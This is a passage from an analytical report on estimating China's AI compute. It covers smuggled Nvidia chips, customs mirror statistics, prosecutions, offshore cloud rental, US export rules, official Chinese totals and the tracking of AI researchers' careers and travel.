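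Resale is more open, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China and dealers need to attract customers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings of separate cards averaged 400. The total implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Two dealers can advertise the same stock, and a dealer can advertise chips before obtaining them.

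### Mirror statistics and the Malaysian gap

A shipment between two countries should appear in the export statistics of one and the import statistics of the other. Analysts can compare the two entries, a method known as mirror statistics. A smuggler in the exporting country may declare servers as something else to avoid American investigators, but the Chinese buyer has broken no Chinese law and has less reason to mislead Chinese customs. Smuggling can therefore produce recorded imports with no matching exports.

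Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100e if it consisted of the kind of servers in the largest smuggling case, about 40,000 if it consisted of H20 servers, and almost none if it consisted of ordinary servers.

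Epoch AI describes the data as "consistent with" smuggling. That caution is justified because two countries' records of the same trade seldom match exactly, even when the trade is legal. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't, but that normally explains a difference of several percent, not a factor of six. Two customs services can also classify the same machine under different codes or record it in different years.

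Shipping through third countries is a stronger innocent explanation for mismatched trade records. China attributes imports to the country that made the goods, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which then ships it to Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia.

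TrendForce reported that the manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor in 2023, and that Supermicro's new capacity there could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Some of the servers that China recorded could therefore have been ordinary machines, or legal ones containing H20s. An analyst could test this explanation by checking whether Malaysia recorded unusually large server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong.

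The motive for a false declaration is also not entirely clear. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law (Fortune, 2025). An exporter therefore did not need false paperwork to avoid a Malaysian licensing rule, although accurate paperwork could have led American investigators to the shipment.

Records of individual shipments are more specific than national totals, but they cover far less trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap.

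C4ADS also searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its totals almost certainly understate the trade. The study is more useful for identifying the buyers, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. An analyst could not learn this from a customs total.

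### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions in 2024 and 2025 totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of the 12 cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e), make up nine-tenths of the computing capacity. Any estimate based on the list therefore depends heavily on what investigators can prove about these two cases.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. The three are Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, who worked in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary company ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them to China.

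The alleged methods show how an inspection can produce a false record. Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the indictment also describes a recording of Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before a scheduled Commerce Department inspection.

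Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The court plans to sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang remains at large.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish that Liaw or Chang is guilty, or that $2.5 billion of servers reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, from April and May 2025. With the same mix of chips, that would be about 29,000 H100e, compared with 141,000 for the full $2.5 billion. But Epoch AI interprets other passages of the indictment as implying that at least half of the servers arrived.

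The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's list includes the remaining 50,000, but those could be in storage, in transit or at another site. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but that doesn't show where the chips are.

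US officials disclosed in November 2026 that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had checked the company in person in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. US authorities told reporters that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

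A week after confirming the investigation, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

Prosecutors in other countries have charged people over smaller shipments, and the charges don't always concern China. In Singapore, a fifth person now faces charges in a case about alleged fraud in buying 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Investigators traced servers in that case to Malaysia, but Fortune reported in June 2025 that their final destination was unknown. In Taiwan, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers in one case entered China, so counting the whole order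 would overstate the arrivals by about three-quarters.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's April 2026 model starts with the alleged cases, reduces them to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and then scales them up to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected:

smuggled capacity = alleged capacity × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The model draws random values for the uncertain quantities thousands of times and produces a range of results. The inputs range from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers reaching China for Supermicro, and from zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. The model also reduces all the cases by about 20% to account for inaccurate reporting. With a median detection rate of 25%, the diversion side gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

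Dividing the full 282,000 H100e of alleged capacity by a detection rate of 0.25 would give 1.1 million, about twice Epoch AI's median of 530,000. Multiplying that median by 0.25 gives about 130,000, so the model in effect includes slightly less than half of the alleged capacity. If that 130,000 is held fixed, halving the detection rate doubles the estimate.

| Assumed share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
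|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 25% | 520,000 H100e |
| 60% | 220,000 H100e |
| 80% | 160,000 H100e |

The totals in the table cover most of the model's 90% range, although only one input changes. Epoch AI gives the 90% range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, so the median draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

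A single detection rate may also be wrong for cases that range from a student with six chips to a scheme worth $2.5 billion, because very large orders are much more likely to attract attention. If investigators have already found most of the giant schemes, the estimate is too high, because a 25% rate adds three units of undetected smuggling for every unit in those schemes. On the other hand, some investigations may still be secret. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the intermediary in the Supermicro case long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

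The resale side of the model starts from the dealers:

smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share sold through vendors

Based on CNAS's work, Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors sold smuggled chips in 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported more than 70 distributors that year, and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI also assumed that each vendor sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Values near the middle of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which brings the total to about 146,000.

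If the average vendor sold 12,000 chips, the same calculation would give 1.1 million. A few large dealers can therefore dominate the result. The *Financial Times* reported that one of them, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips during the months of 2025 when the United States blocked the H20. Epoch AI raised its upper limit for those months to a rate of 40,000 chips a year. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

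Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results from both sides, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this median is closer to the resale figure because both sides sometimes produce very high values that pull the average up.

Averaging also narrows the range. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit on either side. The narrower range is justified only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated, and they are probably somewhat related. Five of the 12 diversion cases, all small, also appear in the resale evidence, and both sides use investigations by some of the same newspapers.

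### Why agreement with other estimates proves little

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended the estimate to 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip China had obtained. Epoch AI converted the results to a common unit.

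| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk, median and 90% range | Epoch AI, median and 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 H100e (13,000 to 599,000), from CNAS | 159,000 H100e (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 H100e (176,000 to 565,000), from ChinaTalk | 480,000 H100e (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 H100e (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's median estimates are about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's for computing capacity but only 25% to 30% higher for the number of chips. The rest of the difference comes from assumptions about chip types. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed more of Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips than ChinaTalk did.

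The ranges overlap widely, but the estimates are far from independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its vendor method and several of its ranges from CNAS, and received feedback from CNAS and ChinaTalk researchers. CNAS and Epoch AI also cite the same two orders, one for 2,400 chips worth $120 million and another worth $103 million. If journalists overestimated what dealers were selling in 2024, all three estimates are probably too high.

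The Malaysian customs gap is a more independent check because it doesn't depend on what dealers told reporters. If the servers resembled Supermicro's, the gap is at most about 180,000 H100e, which is compatible with both the low and the high estimates. Some of those servers may also be part of the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, so adding the gap to Epoch AI's total could count them twice.

### How export rules change the record

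The United States began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it blocked the H20 by requiring a licence. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. Epoch AI attributes a pause in Nvidia's official exports to the tighter controls, and later reported that Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the rules looser on paper but was uncertain how many more chips would legally reach China, and permission to export chips doesn't show that any were sold.

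An export ban can make official records misleading. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally while the United States blocked the H20. Nvidia's accounts would show its Chinese sales falling, but part of the supply had moved to dealers who publish no accounts. If Washington allows legal sales again and Beijing lets the chips in, more of the trade should show up in customs records and company revenue, and smugglers should have fewer customers.

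The current rules took effect on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. Sellers still need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even at addresses outside China. They now also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. The rule also restricts foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

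Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that US-headquartered buyers are exempt from the five-country requirement, but the exporter must report those transactions. Before the rule, a smuggler could avoid needing a licence by naming a buyer in Malaysia. In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes described, shipments to Malaysia or Singapore left the United States with paperwork that appeared valid.

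American officials will therefore have a much better record of who in those five countries is buying advanced chips. Licence applications are normally confidential, so independent researchers will see little of that record, and analysts in Beijing even less. Smugglers may also move to other countries, so if the Malaysian gap shrinks in 2027, an analyst will have to check the trade of Malaysia's neighbours before concluding that smuggling has fallen.

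## Offshore data centers, cloud rental and the national total

A Chinese developer can use an advanced Nvidia chip without importing it. Engineers in Beijing can send work over the internet to a chip in a data center in Malaysia or Japan, and Chinese customs has no import to record. Whether such a chip belongs in China's total depends on what the analyst is counting.

### Location, ownership and use

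Analysts can assign a chip to a country by where it is, who owns it or who uses it, and each method can give a different country. ChinaTalk lists a large cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If Oracle owns the chips there, as cloud companies usually do, each chip counts for Malaysia by location, for the United States by ownership and for China by use.

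Who uses the chips matters most for judging what models a rival could train, but it is harder to observe than the other measures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Cloud companies owned virtually all of this capacity, so a count by ownership would attribute almost none of it to OpenAI. Epoch AI based the estimate on OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity, and got a similar figure, 1.64 million, from reports of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing.

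### Chinese computing abroad

Some offshore capacity is in sites or clusters that a provider builds for one Chinese customer or leases to it for years. In other cases, a Chinese company rents chips from a cloud that also serves customers from other countries. Satellite images can show a dedicated site, but they can't reveal that a Chinese company is renting from a shared cloud.

The reported deals vary greatly in size. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the two deals come to roughly 6,000 and 38,000 H100e.

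ByteDance has larger plans in Malaysia, where it is working with the provider Aolani Cloud to deploy about 500 systems containing 36,000 B200s, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). That is about 90,000 H100e, slightly more than Huawei's Horinger campus has running. But w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reported that Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware in March, so an analyst who counted the whole order then would have overstated the working capacity by a factor of at least 25.

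The user of these chips would be hard to identify from sales records. Aolani planned to buy the servers from Aivres, which assembles them with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's accounts would therefore show a sale to a server maker, and ByteDance's name might appear only in its contract with Aolani.

Even when analysts have measured a site, they may not know who owns the chips in it. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts a campus in Johor at 473 MW and 584,000 H100e, about seven times Horinger's capacity, but lists the chip owner as unknown. If Chinese companies used the whole campus, it would increase the 1.1 million H100e that Epoch AI's ownership data assign to China by about half.

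Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions about whether subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had acquired Blackwell chips without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which clarified that such sales had required a licence since November 2023. If a seller recorded a subsidiary as a Malaysian customer, an ownership count based on those records would attribute its chips to Malaysia rather than China.

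### How much China could be renting

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set limits on the total. For the upper limit, King started with Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and subtracted the chips that Chinese companies could not be renting.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips | about 16 million |
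| Remove computing that US frontier labs use | about 11 million |
| Sort out the unidentified buyers in Epoch AI's "Other" category | about 9 million |

The third row removes about 5 million H100e for the American labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. King includes data centers that opened as late as May 2026, because chips sold in December can take months to enter service. Using Epoch's lower figure would raise the upper limit by a million or more.

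That error is much smaller than the uncertainty about what share of the 9 million rentable H100e Chinese companies actually rent. King has no direct data on this share. Each percentage point equals 90,000 H100e, as much as ByteDance's entire planned deployment with Aolani. China could reach the upper limit only if Chinese companies rented all 9 million.

King's lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from reported deals and is about 7% of the rentable total. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. The lower limit could still be too high if it includes orders that providers have not yet filled.

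ChinaTalk's median estimate was about 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation gave each known project a range of possible sizes, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is largely a guess. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say.

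Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large training runs. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk also doubted that such runs were possible, because of long-distance communication delays, but the heaviest traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data center. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested a more plausible obstacle, China's restrictions on sending user data abroad.

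### What the rules cover

Until November 2026, American export controls mostly did not cover cloud rental, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing over a network was not subject to its rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

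Congress has tried to change this with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips as well as their export. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

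BIS acted before Congress had finished. Its November rule applies to the supply of chips rather than to rental itself. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

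TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would exceed this threshold about seven times over. The threshold applies to the combined total across a group of linked data centers. A company could stay below it by renting a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, but chips scattered this way would be of little use for one large training run.

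Data centers that already provided more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they comply, American officials will receive a list of large offshore suppliers, possibly for the first time. Some providers may instead drop their Chinese customers, and some customers may try harder to hide who they are.

The rule probably leaves a gap for data centers inside the United States. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Tan explained in May that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign, so BIS had few tools to control who used them. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both foreign and American data centers.

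Rules on identifying customers are also incomplete. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* stated in June 2026 that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or report them to the government. The Biden administration had proposed such a duty, according to ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*. For some legal chip exports to China, a narrower rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

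### What cloud providers know and can switch off

Cloud providers have the best evidence of how much computing foreign companies rent. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that providers can already track how much computing each customer uses through ordinary billing. If one account rents 10,000 chips continuously for three months, its bill is better evidence of a possible training run than satellite imagery.

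Billing records still have to be matched to real companies. A developer can hide behind a shell company, disguise its location or divide its work among several providers. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although Tan notes that they are technically able to.

American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a complete ban on cloud rental by Chinese companies could deprive Washington of a source of intelligence about Chinese developers. Tan thinks this legal power is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries.

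In a crisis, the United States could order American providers to close Chinese accounts. It would have less direct control over a Malaysian provider, but it could threaten to cut off that provider's chip supply. Tan warns that Washington can use this leverage only once and that Beijing might retaliate, for example by restricting rare earth exports.

Chips inside China, including smuggled ones, would keep working after a break in relations, although their owners could not rely on Nvidia to repair large clusters. A government that wants to know what a rival could do in that situation therefore needs a separate total that excludes rented computing.

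### Adding up the national total

ChinaTalk's supply-side count is the most complete public attempt to include every source.

| Source of computing | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
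| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total falls to about 1.8 million H100e, so more than a third of the computing China could use in normal times might be unavailable in a crisis.

The 90% range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, as if all four estimates would be wrong in the same direction. If the four errors were unrelated, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million, though that still depends on the four individual ranges being right.

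A day later, ChinaTalk published an estimate by another writer, Nick Corvino, who started with the work that China's AI systems do. Corvino estimated that answering all requests would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously, and assumed that 55% of the chips deployed for this purpose were busy at any moment. Training would take 298 million H100e-hours a year, on chips that each did 2,336 hours of training:

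chips for answering requests = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

chips for training = 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000

all chips = (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The last line assumes that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are operating at any given time. The rest may be in transit, newly installed, in reserve or idle between training runs.

Corvino's result depends mainly on the 20%. A figure of 30% would give 1.9 million H100e, and 10% would give 5.6 million. Corvino based the 20% on conversations and on the range other people commonly propose. Nobody can calculate what share of China's chips is busy without knowing how many chips China has, so the people who suggested 20% may already have had a total in mind. The match with the supply-side count may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, even though the two writers did not share their numbers until both had finished.

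The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. If 20% is the share of all chips operating at a given moment, Corvino should have divided only the operating chips by it. Adding the 237,000 chips answering requests to an average of about 34,000 training models, then dividing by 0.20, gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The demand-side estimate is a useful check against a tenfold error in the total, but it does little to confirm 2.8 million.

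Epoch AI's shares look much lower mainly because it counts differently. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which corresponds to the 1.1 million H100e in its ownership data. That estimate excludes smuggled chips and offshore rental. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips raises the total to about 1.8 million and the share to about 9%.

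Adding ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million H100e for rented computing would bring the total to about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the world's computing. People who quote 5% and people who quote 14% may agree about nearly every chip and differ mainly over which ones to include in the national total.

### Official Chinese figures

China's government publishes national totals in EFLOPS, which might seem to offer a better check. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited an official speech that put the country's AI computing at 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, like the 788 EFLOPS reported for June 2025, an analyst can convert it with the H100's 16-bit speed:

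1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

This is fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. But if the figure is for 8-bit operations, the same total corresponds to only 800,000 H100e.

The growth between the two official figures is also suspicious. If both figures assume 16-bit numbers, China would have added about 800,000 H100e in six months. Epoch AI's central estimates for Huawei's chips and smuggled chips total only about a million H100e for all of 2025. Either China obtained far more chips than outsiders think, or officials began counting more equipment or changed the number format.

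China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* gives another official total, 1,882 EFLOPS. It describes this total as covering all AI-capable computing registered with the authorities, including smart-city systems and commercial clouds. An H100e estimate usually covers only the leading types of AI chip, so the official total could be higher even if both figures were accurate.

The newsletter also compares the total with the international Top500 list of supercomputers. This comparison means little because the Top500 test uses 64-bit operations, which an H100 performs about 15 times more slowly than 16-bit ones, and the list leaves out many of the largest commercial AI data centers.

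Official totals count equipment registered in China, so they presumably leave out the chips that ByteDance and Tencent use in Malaysia and Japan.

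## Researchers, hiring and travel

Outsiders can see where many of a rival state's AI researchers work, because researchers sign papers and keep public profiles. They learn late about moves between employers or countries, often only when someone publishes from a new institution, and they can seldom see what each person is working on.

| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author lists | Stock, sometimes with rough roles | Can omit staff and include people who have left |
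| Online profiles and CVs | Stock and flow | Owners update them late or delete them |
| Patents | Assignment, in the past | Usually appear long after the work |
| Conference attendance | Who still travels and speaks | Visa trouble and cost also keep people away |
| Visa and border records | Flow between countries | Governments keep them confidential |
| Job advertisements | Assignment, in outline | Describe what an employer wants, not what it has |

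### Matching names to careers

Analysts usually start with the names on a set of papers. They look up each name in a database such as OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and note which institutions appear on that person's papers each year. They count a change of institution as a move.

Publication databases can merge several Chinese researchers into one or split one into several, because many different Chinese names become identical in the Latin alphabet. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked 900 Chinese scholars and found that 87 had more than one OpenAlex identity and 72 had none. In Clarivate, a commercial database, 40 identities in the Chinese sample each covered more than one person, compared with five in an American sample of the same size.

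These problems persist. In *Significant errors in author information*, a post on an OpenAlex users' forum, Augustyn (2026) described a record that seemed to combine two researchers, one who studies metal alloys and one who studies proteins.

### DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, applied this method to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model unsettled American markets in January 2025. It covers the 223 people listed as authors on the company's five main papers. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of them and institutional histories for 201.

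Of those 201 authors, 111 (55%) had never held an affiliation outside China. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for only a year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers at home. The median author's work had 249 citations, so they also rejected the common view that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced.

Some careers in the study appear to combine the records of several people. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, took both degrees at Zhejiang University, but the study records repeated moves between China and the United States. The American institutions it lists include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. The study also places 15 people who had recently co-written DeepSeek papers at American institutions in 2025. Some may have left DeepSeek, but others are probably different people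 with the same names.

A merged record combines different people's papers, citations and locations, which makes authors look more experienced and more international than they are. Merging could explain why the authors with American experience had the most citations, but not why over half the authors had never left China, because it would lower that share. Missing records have the opposite effect. For example, a student who spent two years in California without publishing would appear never to have left China.

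Author lists also leave people out. DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors and separately named 53 other contributors in business, compliance, data annotation and design. Forty of the 53 became authors on later papers.

In a June 2026 Hoover Institution update covering seven papers and 356 authors, 145 of the 271 authors with known histories, or 53.5%, had never had an affiliation outside China. The histories of the other 85 are unknown, so the true share could be as low as 41%, if all of them had been affiliated abroad, or as high as 65%, if none had.

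The update also suggests that the records are unstable. In 2025, 31 people had signed all five papers, and in 2026, 31 people had signed all seven, so they should be the same people. The first study found that 14 of them had no affiliation outside China, but the update found only ten. At least four of DeepSeek's core researchers had therefore gained a foreign affiliation in the records within about a year, probably because the database changed rather than because they travelled.

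### Where leading Chinese researchers work

Checking each career by hand can avoid many of these mistakes, but it covers fewer people. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up a sample from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank, MacroPolo, first published in 2020. The sample is the 675 researchers who wrote 175 papers chosen at random from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these researchers, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere.

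With only 100 people, the margin of error gives a range of about 79% to 92%. The study also classifies institutions by their headquarters, so someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed. Still, the result is close to the 88% stay rate for Chinese PhD graduates in MacroPolo's *AI Talent*.

The Hoover update seems to contradict this, since it concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave. But its sample was people credited on a Chinese company's papers, so most of those with American training were very likely to have returned to China. Measuring the share of researchers who leave requires starting with people who were in the United States, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

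The number of researchers in China seems to have grown mainly because more of them never left. Between the 2019 and 2022 versions of the tracker, the share of leading researchers at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Both figures are based on conference papers, so researchers at a laboratory that stopped publishing would not be counted.

Averages and counts of moves can also obscure the people who matter most, because they give everyone the same weight. One of the ten who moved to China, for example, was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

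### What a job advertisement can reveal

Job advertisements are one of the few public clues to what staff are assigned to work on. Suppose a company in Shanghai advertises for an engineer who has kept training runs going on 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. This suggests that the company uses those chips, that it has or plans a cluster of roughly that size, and that it trains models as well as running them. If it also advertises for robotics specialists, it may be pursuing research in robotics.

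Job advertisements can mislead, because employers copy each other's advertisements, ask for more experience than the job needs and leave notices online after filling the post. A dozen advertisements for the same unusual skill are much better evidence than one. A company that wants secrecy can recruit privately, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that intelligence agencies might detect hiring through financial records.

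There seems to be no well-documented public case in which a job advertisement revealed the size of a Chinese AI cluster. For now, job advertisements are more useful for choosing which company to examine than for estimating how many chips it has.

### Travel limits

In 2025, Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. By May 2026, some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore, *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In choosing them, officials considered each person's importance to the country as well as their seniority and employer.

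In September, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relayed a further Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. It was unclear how many families this affected.

Details can change when other outlets repeat such reports. Citing Bloomberg's May report, The Next Web wrote in *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* that top researchers had to surrender their passports to their employers. Bloomberg mentioned employers holding passports only at state-owned enterprises.

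China's new rules on leaving the country took effect on September 15. Zhou (2026) explains in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that the government can ban citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. These bans have no fixed time limit. Officials must inform the person in writing unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Some people may therefore not know they are banned, and outsiders have little chance of counting them.

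### Do restrictions and silence point to a secret program?

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that work on nuclear fission and the names of the field's leading researchers had disappeared from American and British journals. He inferred that those researchers were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. China has long restricted the travel of its nuclear scientists, so an analyst might likewise infer that AI researchers under such limits are doing similarly secret work.

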